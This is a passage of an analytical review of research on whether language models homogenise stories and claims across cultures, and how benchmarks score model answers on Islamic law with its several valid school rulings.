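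The argument depends on how precisely the chatbot describes its source. A user who reads "the talks of Swami Sarvapriyananda" knows which school to expect, but one who reads "Islamic question answering" can't tell that the collection is mostly Shia. The argument also depends on the answer coming from the source, and Mandikal found that the model sometimes picked out a word in a passage and invented something irrelevant and false. Some companies also disclose too little for anyone to make an informed choice. Just Like Me, which sells video calls with an AI Jesus, told the Associated Press (via KSL) that it trained the model on the King James Bible and sermons, but it has not identified the preachers.

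## Whether model-written stories and claims lose variety

People use language models to look things up, but also to write stories, finish their sentences and explain subjects at length. Much of this text ends up online, where the developers of later models collect it. If it is less varied than what people write, uncommon versions could become rarer with each generation of models. Researchers call this loss of variety homogenisation. Studies of stories have mostly found it, but the largest study of factual claims found that newer models make more varied claims than older ones.

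### One plot for 236 nationalities

Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, prompted OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini with "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". They repeated this for 236 nationalities and collected 50 stories for each, 11,800 in all. Nearly all the stories they read had the same plot. A protagonist lives in or returns to a small town or village and finds that it has lost touch with its heritage or faces a threat. The protagonist then organises a festival or another event that brings the community together.

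The local details do change. The Norwegian stories have fjords and forest spirits, and 20 of the 50 are titled "The Whispering Pines". The American stories have no spirits, and 23 of their titles begin with "The Last Train". In Ramanujan's terms, these stories are indexical because they fill a shared structure with local detail, but they rarely use that detail to express a contrary meaning. Norway's best-known folktales have almost the opposite plot. Their hero Askeladden, the Ash Lad, leaves home, outwits his opponents, wins a princess and half a kingdom, and never thinks of going back.

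Rettberg and Wigers closely read the stories for four nationalities and sampled many others. They found little new after the first ten from each country, though they did not measure how similar the plots were. They also found exceptions, such as some Indian stories in which the hero wants to leave the village for an education, although many of these heroes later return.

Rettberg and Wigers used only one model and one prompt, and they ask whether the prompt caused the similarity. The word "potential" in the prompt may matter a great deal. They included it because the model often summarised existing novels without it in early tests. The experiment therefore steered the model away from each country's existing stories, and a request for an Askeladden tale might well produce the right plot. The experiment also didn't compare the model's stories with human-written ones. Commercial writers can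 be formulaic too. In a New York Times analysis that Rettberg and Wigers cite, 40% of 424 Hallmark television films had a heroine who returns to her home town.

### Stories checked by local readers

In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) asked 108 people from 71 places in India to check stories set in their own towns and villages. Six models wrote the 540 stories, and each annotator read five in a mixture of English and their own language. The annotators marked an average of 5.42 faults per story and found at least one in 88% of the stories.

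The 88% figure covers much more than lost variety. Annotators could mark seven kinds of fault, including bad grammar, wrong geography, breaks in logic, cultural mistakes and clichés. Language errors were the most common fault in the stories written in Indian languages, while cultural inaccuracies were the most common in the English stories, at about 0.8 per story.

Oversimplification is the category closest to the loss of a version. In the focus groups and surveys the researchers used to develop their categories, one reader objected that GPT-4, in a story about a Kolkata wedding, had called the floor decoration *rangoli*, a name used across much of India, instead of *alpana*, the Bengali form. Another pointed out that GPT-4 had described the dawn music at a Kerala temple as Carnatic, the classical music of South India, when Kerala's temples have their own style, *sopanam*.

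A model can also avoid faults by leaving out local detail, so a simple count of faults would favour blander stories. Llama 3.3 had the fewest faults per story, 3.5, but it included the fewest culturally specific items, about 46 per story compared with 87 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Annotators found fault with 8.6% of Llama's items and 4.5% of Gemini's.

Bhagat and colleagues then turned the marked passages into 1,683 questions to test whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge. The models answered 76.9% correctly in English and 59.8% in Indian languages. They did about as well on English questions based on their own mistakes, with most scores changing by less than five points, although Gemini's fell from 86.3% to 78.0%. The models often had the relevant fact but failed to use it, much as a model can recount a telling of the Rama story when asked but never produce it unprompted.

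But answering a question is easier than writing a scene, because the question identifies the detail that matters. For example, one question is which of three dishes from Odisha people don't usually serve at wedding feasts. A model writing a wedding scene gets no such cue to check the menu. Also, 43% of the English questions were multiple choice or true/false, so some correct answers were probably guesses.

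Only one annotator judged each story, which matters where customs vary. In the focus groups and surveys, one participant objected to a wedding scene with *Kashi Yatra*, in which the groom pretends to renounce the world, because "Kashi Yatra is not a ritual in our culture". Many Brahmin families in South India include it in their weddings, so the objection may be true of the participant's own community but not of others. When two people checked the same question, they agreed only 68.5% of the time on whether it had a single clear answer.

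### Indian and American writers with autocomplete

A model can also affect how people describe their own traditions. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English: one each on a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for leave. About half the writers saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The average similarity between an Indian and an American piece on the same subject, measured with embeddings, was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them.

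This rise alone cannot show which group moved towards the other, because both groups had suggestions and the measure is the same in either direction. The researchers therefore compared each group's assisted writing with the other group's unassisted writing. Suggestions moved Indian writing towards the Americans' unassisted style by 0.22 standard deviations and American writing towards the Indians' by 0.12, both small effects. Indian writers also took more of their text from the suggestions (53%, compared with 42% for Americans), which may explain part of the difference. Writers within each country became more alike, so the Americans lost variety too.

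The evidence is also less certain than the reported statistics imply. The researchers compared 2,784 pairs of unassisted pieces and treated each pair as a separate observation, but only 53 people wrote the pieces. A different test, in which a program guessed each writer's country from the text, gave a similar result. The program was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. On the leave emails, which don't call for mention of food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, so the suggestions seem to have changed style as well as subject matter.

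The essays about festivals and food show what such a change can remove. One Indian writer without suggestions described Diwali as a time to worship the goddess Lakshmi, light earthen lamps and worship cows. Another, with suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but not worship, and wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". One writer without suggestions described making biryani in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, while one with suggestions praised biryani's "rich flavors and spices". Agarwal and colleagues chose these examples from different people, so the examples illustrate the effect but don't measure it.

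GPT-4o's first suggestion for a favourite festival was always Christmas, but this hardly changed what Indians chose. Three of the 24 who wrote without suggestions chose Christmas, as did five of the 36 who wrote with them. Most people still wrote about their own festival, but the risk is that they described it more generically.

### Pabuji, Sangam poetry and Bengali folk tales

In a small study, *Which India Survives Translation?*, Rathore (2026) asked Claude Sonnet and Gemini for stories from particular traditions, which none of the experiments above did. One was an epic that priests sing in front of a painted scroll, about Pabuji, a hero of Rajasthan who protects cattle. The others were Sangam poetry, a body of Tamil poems about love and war from roughly two thousand years ago, and Bengali folk tales from a collection published in 1883. Each model answered nine prompts three times, which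 gave 54 outputs. Rathore compared them with 42 passages from the three traditions in English translation.

The models clearly distinguished the traditions. On average, the similarity between their outputs and passages from the right tradition was 0.55 to 0.66, compared with 0.41 to 0.56 for passages from the other two. Rathore then averaged the embeddings of each model's outputs for each tradition and compared the averages. The similarity between these averages was 0.52 to 0.66, which Rathore considers high for such different traditions and interprets as partial homogenisation.

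That interpretation depends on how similar the authentic passages are to one another, which Rathore does not report. If their averages also scored about 0.6, the models would have lost no variety by this measure, but if they scored 0.3, the loss would be large. Rathore relies on a plot in which the authentic passages form separate clusters, but the model outputs do too, and such plots don't reliably preserve the distances between clusters.

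Averaging also raises similarity, because it cancels out much of what is peculiar to each story. Suppose that a model writes nine stories for each tradition, that two stories from the same tradition have a typical similarity of *a*, and that two from different traditions have a typical similarity of *b*. The similarity between the two averages is then

*b* ÷ (1/9 + 8*a*/9).

If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, the result is 0.4 ÷ 0.644, or about 0.62. A score in Rathore's range could therefore come from individual stories that are much less alike than their averages. A fair test would average nine authentic passages from each tradition and compare those averages in the same way.

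Rathore also tried prompts in Hindi, Tamil and Bengali. Similarity to the authentic passages fell by 11 to 27 points on a 100-point scale.

| Tradition | English prompts | Regional-language prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pabuji epic (Hindi prompts) | 0.730 | 0.468 |
| Sangam poetry (Tamil prompts) | 0.616 | 0.504 |
| Bengali folk tales (Bengali prompts) | 0.665 | 0.393 |

The measure probably caused part of this drop. The embedding model was trained mainly on English, and all the authentic passages were in English translation. A faithful retelling in Tamil would probably score lower than an exact English translation of it. Rathore acknowledges this problem. A simple check would be to translate the English outputs into the three languages and score them again. Since the content would be the same, any drop in scores would come from the measure or the translation.

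Some of the fall may still be real. In the study by Bhagat and colleagues, human readers found more faults in stories in Indian languages, and a program counted fewer culturally specific items in those stories than in English ones. But each regional-language score in Rathore's table is an average of only six outputs, and Rathore did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. The Hindi prompts for Pabuji were also not in the tradition's own language, because the priests sing his epic in Rajasthani.

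Embeddings are a poor tool for finding versions. Shared names can raise similarity scores, and Rathore suspects that words such as "Pabuji" and "Marwar" did so for the Rajasthani stories. Embeddings can also miss contradictions. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared the sentence "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" with its direct denial and got a similarity of 0.94.

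### Counting claims instead of comparing wording

Wright and colleagues therefore counted claims. They define epistemic diversity as the diversity of claims about the world in a set of model outputs. They put 200 differently worded prompts, such as a request for an essay, to 27 models on each of 155 topics. Thirty of the topics were general, such as democracy, and the rest concerned people and events from 12 countries. A language model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and another program grouped claims that implied each other. The researchers then calculated a score that ecologists use to measure the variety of species:

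*D* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*),

where *pᵢ* is the share of claims in group *i*. If a model makes 100 different claims equally often, *D* is 100. If a few claims dominate, *D* is lower. In the invented example of Lakshmana's line, a 70/30 split between two accounts gives a score of 1.84, and a 97/3 split gives 1.14, barely more than a single account. Rare claims take longer to turn up, so the researchers also adjusted the samples to make them about equally complete.

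The score generally rose with newer versions of Llama, Gemma and OpenAI's models, but not with newer versions of Alibaba's Qwen. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had the highest average of any model in the study at 2,621, more than five times GPT-4o's. The top 40 Google results for each topic scored higher still, at 3,110, and the true gap is probably larger because the sample of search results was less complete. Retrieval raised a model's score by about 657, from a typical 940. Large models scored lower than small ones, perhaps because they memorise more and so repeat the same claims.

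These scores measure the variety that many people would see in total if each worded the question differently. One person who reads a single answer sees far less. Different claims can also come from the same version. A model that added more minor characters and place names from Valmiki's poem would score higher without including any other telling. Invented claims would also raise the score, because it doesn't measure accuracy. The rise shows that newer models' answers contain a greater variety of claims, which could reflect more versions, more detail about one version, or more mistakes.

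Wright and colleagues also examined whose knowledge the models reflected. For eight countries, they matched claims the models made without retrieval to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The models reflected significantly more of the English articles' content for five of the countries, and significantly more of the local-language articles' content for none. Topics about the United States had the best coverage. Every prompt was in English, so the models might have drawn on more local knowledge if asked in other languages.

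Retrieval increased variety most for general topics and for topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China. The researchers ran their searches from the United States. Countries whose search results contained more varied claims gained more. The choice of topics also limits what the study can show about traditions. Most topics were politicians, conflicts and social issues. Each needed a reasonably good article in the English Wikipedia, so a local epic with a short article or none would not have qualified.

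### The knowledge collapse hypothesis

Andrew Peterson, whom Wright and colleagues quote, fears a "knowledge collapse" in which models give people access to an ever narrower set of views. This would happen through a loop in which models favour common views, people publish what they learn from the models, and later models train on what was published. Rettberg and Wigers found a possible example in Gathertales, a website that lets readers browse stories by country. Most of its stories appear to be AI-generated, and a developer collecting folk tales could easily mistake them for genuine ones.

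A small calculation shows how fast the loop could reduce variety. Suppose 70% of a model's accounts of Sita's abduction include Lakshmana's line, and each new model trains only on the previous model's answers, sampled at a temperature of 0.5. The share with the line rises to 84%, then 97%, then 99.9% after three rounds. But people keep writing new text and old books remain available, so any such loss should be much slower in practice.

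Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether a group of different models would degrade less than a single model when repeatedly trained on model-generated text. They divided a set of Wikipedia training text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 identical copies of a small model. In each of ten rounds, the copies generated text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among them as training data for the next round. They then measured each model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average pretraining penalty, −log *p*, so lower is better.

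A single model did best for the first few rounds but then deteriorated quickly. Over all ten rounds, groups of four had the best average score. With a model almost three times as large, groups of 16 did best. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text each round helped, especially for a single model, but groups still did better in the long run.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts Wikipedia, not how many versions of a tradition it can give. Hodel and West also divided the text at random, so no copy specialised in one region or school. Each copy in a large group trained on less generated text per round, and they think both this and learning from different models limited the damage. Their result supports the idea that several different models preserve more information than one, but it does not show whether a rare telling would survive. The major commercial models may also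 differ less from one another than the copies in these groups did, since Jiang and colleagues found that models from different companies often give similar answers.

### Why stories and claims may give different results

Wright and colleagues' finding that claims have become more varied counts against the view that models are already becoming narrower in every respect. It does not rule out a later collapse, because they measured models released up to August 2025, and the loop would take effect only as more of the web came from models.

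The finding by Wright and colleagues is also compatible with repetitive stories, because they left out creative-writing prompts and so did not test plots. A model can add claims to an essay on the partition of India by going into more detail. It can also add detail to stories, such as fjords in one and olive trees in another, while every hero still returns home to organise a festival. The TALES results fit this explanation, since the models answered questions about local customs better than they used those customs in fiction.

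The age of the models may explain part of the difference. Rettberg and Wigers used a smaller and older model than GPT-5, and some of the largest gains in the variety of claims came with the newest models. But Schaeffer and colleagues tested newer models on open-ended requests and found them about as repetitive as older ones. One answer also still dominated when they counted metaphors for time, a measure that did not depend on embeddings.

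Results also depend on the measure, so the same answers can look almost unchanged by one and much more varied by another. When Wright and colleagues applied the embedding method of Jiang and colleagues to their own responses, most of the rise in variety disappeared, although GPT-5 still stood out. The effects of retrieval and model size also disappeared.

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking GPT-4o and GPT-5 to explain the Pabuji epic and to tell an episode from it, many times each. People who know the epic would record which events appear and which singers' versions they follow, then do the same for transcripts of several real performances. If GPT-5 covered more versions than GPT-4o in its explanations but not in its stories, the type of writing would matter more than the age of the model. If GPT-5 covered more versions in both, the single plot that Rettberg and Wigers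 found may be partly a feature of older models.

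## Islamic law as a test with several correct answers

Islamic law is the tradition in which researchers have most closely measured how language models handle several valid versions. Muslim jurists have compared their schools' rulings in writing for centuries, and modern encyclopaedias list the rulings side by side. Researchers can therefore check a model's answer against a particular school's ruling instead of a general idea of what Islam teaches.

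Sunni Muslims have four main schools of law, each named after an early jurist. The Hanafi school has most of its followers in Turkey, Central Asia and South Asia, the Maliki in North and West Africa, the Shafi'i in Southeast Asia and East Africa, and the Hanbali in Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Shia Muslims, who make up roughly 10% to 15% of all Muslims, have their own schools, which rely on different collections of hadith and give special authority to imams descended from Muhammad. The largest is the Twelver or Ja'fari school, which is the main school in Iran and Iraq. The Zaydi school of Yemen and the Ismaili school are smaller.

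Whether men must pray in congregation is a typical disagreement. Muslims pray five times a day, and every school encourages men to pray together. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) gives three Sunni rulings on whether they have to. Shafi'is consider it a communal obligation, so once enough people in a place pray together, nobody else there has to join them. Hanbalis consider it each man's own duty, and Malikis consider it recommended. Hanafi jurists usually call it an emphasised sunna, a regular practice of the Prophet that a man should not neglect without a reason, though some class it as obligatory. Twelver jurists strongly recommend it. A healthy man who lives beside a mosque and always prays at home is therefore neglecting a duty under Hanbali law but only forgoing a reward under Maliki law.

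The question "What is the ruling on congregational prayer?" therefore has several correct answers, and anyone writing an answer key has to decide how to handle them. Researchers have tried five approaches.

| Answer key | Typical question | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| One key per school | What do Shafi'is hold? | The Shafi'i ruling only |
| Every option valid | What is the ruling? | Any option; the choices show a preference |
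| Forced choice between branches | Is it the Sunni or the Shia answer? | Either; the choices show a leaning |
| Any legitimate ruling | What is the ruling? | The ruling of any recognised school |
| The disagreement itself | How do the schools differ? | An accurate account of the difference |

### One key per school

The most direct approach is to name a school in the question and mark the answer by that school's ruling. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this kind called FiqhQA (*fiqh* is Islamic jurisprudence). Its 120 questions, mostly about worship, come from a Kuwaiti encyclopaedia of law. Each question has an answer from each of the four Sunni schools in both Arabic and English, which gives 960 question-answer pairs. One question is whether to hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere, as Muhammad once did for a king of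 Ethiopia. Hanafis and Malikis hold that this prayer was a privilege of the Prophet alone, while Shafi'is and Hanbalis treat it as an example to follow.

GPT-4o graded the answers of six models, including its own, as wrong, partly correct or fully correct. The table shows the percentage of each model's answers that were fully correct, for the three best models. Fanar is an Arabic-centred model from Qatar.

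| Model and language | Hanafi | Hanbali | Shafi'i | Maliki | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 56 | 49 | 41 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4o, Arabic | 30 | 28 | 29 | 26 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, English | 50 | 42 | 36 | 34 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Arabic | 31 | 26 | 28 | 17 | 26 |
| Fanar, English | 35 | 35 | 42 | 35 | 37 |
| Fanar, Arabic | 31 | 29 | 28 | 23 | 28 |

GPT-4o's 19-point gap between Hanafi and Maliki law in English is about three times the standard error for 120 questions per school, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Atif and colleagues suspect that the web has more Hanafi material, on sites such as IslamQA.org. They write that Gemini shows no such disparity, but in their own figures its gap is 16 points in English and 14 in Arabic.

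The answer key could also have caused some of the gap. The research team knew the Hanafi school best and corrected mistakes they noticed in several entries, so the Hanafi key may be more accurate. The results are mixed. GPT-4o's gap shrinks to four points when the same questions and rulings are in Arabic, as one would expect if it had learned Hanafi law mainly from English websites. Gemini's gap hardly shrinks. Fanar has no Hanafi advantage in English, although a more accurate key should help every model. On Abdelaal and colleagues' Arabic multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o did worst on Hanafi law (75.9%) and best on Hanbali law (83.7%). A claim that GPT-4o knows Hanafi law best would therefore need to specify the language and the test.

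GPT-4o's fully correct answers fell from 46% in English to 28% in Arabic, but its wrong answers rose only from 17% to 19%. Most of the change was from fully to partly correct. Under Atif and colleagues' marking scheme, an answer could be marked "partly correct" because it added relevant information that was not in the key. They concede that such answers arguably deserve full marks. If GPT-4o wrote fuller answers in Arabic, some of the fall would come from the marking rather than a loss of knowledge.

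An answer key for each school also has to allow for its vocabulary. In Hanafi law *wajib* is a grade of duty just below *fard*, while in other schools the two words are generally synonyms. A marker who always treats them as synonyms will pass some wrong Hanafi answers, and one who always treats them as different will fail correct answers from the other schools. Atif and colleagues did not include this distinction in the marking instructions. GPT-4o, which marked the answers, also drafted and translated the question-answer pairs, which people then checked, so it may have favoured wording like its own. However, its marks agreed with those of human annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

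For a tenth of the questions, Atif and colleagues told the models to reply "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt. Gemini then declined to answer about 90% of the Arabic questions and got very few wrong, while GPT-4o declined none of the English questions and got about 45% wrong. Declining is much safer than inventing a ruling, but it leaves a Maliki who asks about a settled point of Maliki law without an answer.

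Elmahjub and colleagues tied each reference answer in their test, IslamicLegalBench, to a particular book. Its 718 questions come from 38 works by jurists of seven schools: the four main Sunni schools, the Zahiris (a Sunni school with few followers today), the Twelvers and the Zaydis. For most questions the prompt names the book, its author and its school, and a judge model compares the reply with the reference answer. GPT-5 scored highest of the nine models, with 67.65%.

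That score is the average of 13 task scores, so a task with five questions counts as much as one with 267. When every question counts equally, GPT-5's score is about 77%. The 267 questions ask whether a named book discusses a certain concept. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, answered 97.8% of them correctly after seeing examples, but only 8.8% of the questions that asked for a list of legal conditions. The correct answer to most of the 267 may be "yes".

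The test covers seven schools but has only five questions that compare them. The published sample contrasts Abu Hanifa with Abu Yusuf, who was his student and belonged to the same school. The 51 questions with a false premise are a better check on whether models distinguish the schools. One of them describes a famous Hanafi book as a major Maliki work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 challenged 47 of the 51 premises, while GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, accepted 44.

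### Four correct options

To find which school a model follows by default, Abdelaal and colleagues produced questions from a work by the Egyptian scholar Abd al-Rahman al-Jaziri that compares the four Sunni schools. Of the 4,000 Arabic questions, 800 name no school and offer four options, each the ruling of a different school. The model must reply with a single letter. A model with no preference should choose each school about 25% of the time.

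The 26 models had different preferences. Gemini 3 Flash split its choices almost evenly, GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali option 35.6% of the time, and Arabic-specialised models chose the Hanafi option 32% to 33% of the time. To judge whether such differences could be chance, Abdelaal and colleagues used the chi-squared statistic,

χ² = Σ (*Oᵢ* − *E*)² ÷ *E*,

where *Oᵢ* is the number of times the model chose school *i* and *E* is the number expected from an even split. Because they tested 26 models, they required stronger evidence than usual, equivalent to a chi-squared of about 15. They report that only Claude Opus 4.5, at 16.06, passed.

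These figures are inconsistent if all 800 answers counted. An even split would give each school 200 answers, and GPT-5.1's Hanbali share would be about 285. Even if the other three schools shared the rest equally, with about 172 each, the result would be

(85² + 3 × 28²) ÷ 200 ≈ 48,

three times the figure for Claude Opus 4.5. If the other shares were uneven, it would be higher still.

The most likely explanation is that the researchers counted fewer answers. Abdelaal and colleagues state that they scored models on all 3,200 of the other legal questions, 780 of which compare schools. Yet in their breakdown, 25 of the 26 models have a cross-school score that is a multiple of 1/35, which fits a total of 35 questions. The scores for the individual schools also fit small totals, and together the scores suggest about 795 questions, roughly a quarter of the stated number. If the researchers also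 used about a quarter of the 800 preference questions, say 205, GPT-5.1 would have chosen the Hanbali option 73 times. Its chi-squared would then be at least 12, which is below the threshold and fits the reported result.

The Arabic-specialised models gave so few answers that their Hanafi preference could easily be chance. If the other schools split the rest evenly, a 33% share of 205 answers gives a chi-squared of about 7, which is below even the usual threshold of 7.8 for a single test. Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that the preference reflects training text from the Gulf, "where Hanafi jurisprudence predominates", but it does not predominate there. Saudi Arabia and Qatar are mainly Hanbali, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates have strong Maliki traditions, and most Omanis are Ibadi Muslims or Sunnis of non-Hanafi schools. If the preference is real, a likelier source is text from Egypt,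 Jordan or Syria, where family law has Hanafi roots dating from Ottoman rule.

An even split may also be the wrong standard. One sample question asks whether a previously married woman may marry without a guardian. The Hanafi option is that the marriage is valid, and the other three are that it is invalid, in slightly different words. A model with no view might split its answers evenly between the two rulings, choosing the Hanafi option 50% of the time and each of the others about 17%. A model that always sided with the majority of schools would never choose the Hanafi option. In both cases the test would record a strong preference for or against one school, when the model was only choosing between two rulings. Grouping options that amount to the same ruling would fix this.

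More accurate models tended to have a more even split, with a correlation between accuracy and imbalance of −0.38, or −0.53 when calculated from the models' ranks. The link is moderate, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 are clear exceptions, since both were among the eight most accurate models but had marked preferences. An even split is weak evidence of fairness, because a model that picked letters at random would produce one without knowing any law. Because each model gave only its most likely answer, a slight preference for one school on every question would look the same as a complete one.

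### A forced choice between Sunni and Shia answers

In *SectEval*, Maheshwari, Gajkeshwar and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to the division between Sunni and Shia Islam. They gave 15 models 88 questions in English and Hindi, each with one Sunni and one Shia answer. Topics include who should have led the Muslims after Muhammad's death, how to pray, and the sources of law.

Some of the questions have no correct answer as worded. One asks whether, "according to Islam", all of Muhammad's companions were just. Sunnis generally say yes and Shia no. A good answer would explain this disagreement, but the model can only choose yes or no. The labels can also be wrong. Another question asks for the correct position of the hands in prayer and labels "open" (arms at the sides) as Shia and "folded" as Sunni, but many Malikis, who are Sunni, pray with their arms at their sides. On congregational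 prayer, the Maliki ruling is also closer to the Twelver Shia ruling than to that of the Hanbalis, who are Sunni too.

In English, Maheshwari and colleagues report that several large models leaned towards Shia answers. DeepSeek-V3 chose them 56.2% of the time and GPT-4o 51.9%, while Google's small Gemma-3-4b chose Sunni answers 57% of the time. With 88 questions, these leanings are well within chance. The standard deviation for a model that flips a coin is

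√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 88) ≈ 0.053,

so about 95% of such models would score between 40% and 60%. None of the 15 models fell outside that range in English. In Hindi one clearly did, Llama-3.2-3B, which chose Sunni answers 75% of the time.

According to the same paper's abstract, users could get completely different religious advice by switching languages, because DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o favour Shia answers in English and Sunni answers in Hindi. But the count of individual changes contradicts this. GPT-4o changed 17 answers from Shia to Sunni and 22 from Sunni to Shia, a small net move towards Shia answers that could easily be chance. DeepSeek-V3 had a similar result. Only three of the 15 models had a statistically significant net change, two towards Sunni answers and one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, towards Shia answers. None of the three changes would remain significant after a correction for testing 15 models,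 like the one Abdelaal and colleagues applied.

GPT-4o still gave a different answer in Hindi to 39 of the 88 questions (44%). A model that guessed at random in both languages would change about half of its answers. Grok-4-fast changed only 15. A user who switched languages could not predict which branch of Islam GPT-4o's changed answers would favour.

The effect of the user's country is much stronger. Maheshwari and colleagues added a sentence such as "I am from Iran" to the prompt, using three countries with Shia majorities and three with Sunni majorities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the Sunni answer 9.1% of the time for a user from Iran and 64.4% for one from Saudi Arabia. That difference is more than nine times its standard error if all 88 answers counted, and more than six times if only half did. (The number matters because 64.4% is not a whole number of answers out of 88. The researchers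 may have dropped some replies, or averaged probabilities instead of counting choices.)

Most of the shift came from mentioning Iran. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the Sunni answer 54.1% of the time when no country was given. Mentioning Saudi Arabia raised that figure by about 10 points, and mentioning Iran lowered it by 45. In Hindi, Grok-4-fast made a similar adjustment, from 8.9% for Iran to 80% for Saudi Arabia, while Llama-3.2-3B barely changed, with 77.8% and 80%. Country is only a rough guide to whether someone is Sunni or Shia, since Iran has millions of Sunni citizens and Saudi Arabia has a large Shia minority. These results also don't show whether a model should adapt in this way.

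The order of the options may also have skewed the results. In all four sample questions that Maheshwari and colleagues print, the Shia answer is option A and the Sunni answer is option B, and they don't mention shuffling the options. Small models often favour a particular letter. If the order was always the same, Llama-3.2-3B's steady 75% to 80% of Sunni answers in Hindi might reflect a preference for the letter B. Option order could not explain the country effect in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the options stayed the same when the country changed.

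The models' answers also depended on how they were asked. When Maheshwari and colleagues had the models reason step by step, all 15 chose more Sunni than Shia answers in English, with Sunni shares ranging from 55.7% to 68.5%. GPT-4o's Sunni share rose from 48.1% when it answered directly to 65.2%. The researchers attribute the leaning to the larger amount of Sunni text in training data. This is plausible, but the same models, with the same training, showed no common leaning when they answered directly. Reasoning may lead a model to recall the majority's position and then choose it.

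Totals can also hide differences between topics. Averaged over the 15 models in English, 62.2% of answers on history and faith were Shia, while 58% of those on fasting, pilgrimage and marriage were Sunni. A model could score close to 50% overall and still give one branch's account of history and the other's rules for fasting.

### Accepting any legitimate ruling

A test can avoid penalising any school by accepting every recognised ruling, which is how Elbadry, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) describe their marking in *SAHM*. Their test of Arabic and Islamic finance includes 2,000 questions from online fatwas about matters such as interest, insurance and zakat. For 289 of these (14.4%), the reference answer flags a significant dispute, in which recognised schools reach different rulings and not just different reasons for the same one.

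The share was 22% for zakat, where jurists disagree about how to calculate what a person owes, and 8% for *riba* (usury or interest), which all schools prohibit. So most of these questions have one answer that Muslim jurists broadly agree on, and treating every point of Islamic law as disputed would make a test as misleading as treating none as disputed.

Elbadry and colleagues write that for disputed questions the reference answers give the valid alternatives and the marking rubric allows any legitimate ruling. But the rubric they print doesn't include that instruction. Under it, the judge model rates how well an answer matches the reference, gives up to four of the ten points for stating the same central ruling, and separately flags answers that contradict the reference. A judge may well accept either side of a dispute if the reference sets out both, but a correct answer from another school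 could lose most of its marks if the reference mentions that view only in passing or not at all.

The choice of sources makes this more likely for some schools than for others. Eight of the 13 fatwa sites are Saudi, and several carry the rulings of individual Saudi scholars, who mostly work in or near the Hanbali tradition. While cleaning the text, Elbadry and colleagues usually removed the name of the scholar being asked. The model then receives a general question about Islamic law, with no indication of whose ruling the reference contains.

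Elbadry and colleagues defend the marking with a study of 500 wrong answers. Two annotators found many wrong rulings and invented quotations, and the paper concludes that the failures were real mistakes rather than legitimate alternatives. Invented quotations are certainly mistakes, but the annotators judged rulings against the same reference answers, so a valid ruling missing from them could still have counted as wrong. A stronger check would be to have jurists from several schools mark the answers to the 289 disputed questions and report those scores separately.

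The benchmark also has a stricter, multiple-choice version of the same 2,000 questions. Each question has one correct option and three that are meant to be clearly wrong. Under the guidelines, annotators must reject a question if more than one option could be correct. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 91.75% on this version, so it can usually find the ruling in the source fatwa, but the checks should have removed any question with two correct rulings.

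### Asking about the disagreement

Abdelaal and colleagues include 780 questions about where the four Sunni schools agree or differ. One is about travellers shortening their prayers. The correct option is that the schools disagree about whether this is obligatory, an emphasised sunna or a permission. The wrong options include the claim that only Hanafis allow it.

This kind of answer key doesn't have to favour a school, and it tests what a student of Islamic law in general needs to know. Models scored lower on these questions than on most other legal questions. Abdelaal and colleagues give the best score as 76.7% in their discussion and 82.9% in their detailed results, both below the 89.1% that Gemini 3 Flash reached on legal questions overall. In other questions, the models sometimes gave one school's ruling when the question had named another, so they may not reliably associate each ruling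 with its school. Recognising a correct summary among four options is also easier than writing one without them, as a chatbot has to when someone asks it about shortened prayers.

### Disagreement that tests leave out

Test-writers also remove disagreement before they test a model, usually to make the answer key easier to defend. The largest omission is Shia law. FiqhQA covers only the four Sunni schools, and so do the legal questions of Abdelaal and colleagues, who acknowledge the gap and plan to add Shia schools. IslamicLegalBench includes Shia law, but only seven of its 38 books are Twelver or Zaydi. A model could do very well on most of these tests without being able to answer questions about the law that most Iranians follow.

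Some researchers avoid disputes by testing only what scholars agree on. Lahmar and colleagues did this in 2025 with a test called IslamTrust. According to Abdelaal and colleagues, GPT-4 matched consensus Islamic ethics on this test 66.5% of the time. Maheshwari and colleagues describe the same standard as a Sunni consensus, which is different from an Islamic consensus because Shia scholars may reject a point on which all Sunni schools agree.

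Hadith scholars also disagree about whether to grade particular reports about Muhammad as authentic, good, weak or fabricated, and a jurist who considers a report weak may reject a ruling based on it. Abdelaal and colleagues asked models to assign these grades to reports from the six main Sunni collections. They removed reports that appear in nearly the same words in several collections with different grades. This avoids marking a defensible grade as wrong, but it also means that the test cannot show whether a model knows that scholars disagree about a report. For the "fabricated" category, they used lines from Arabic poems instead of reports that scholars have actually rejected, so a model only needs to recognise that these lines are not hadith.

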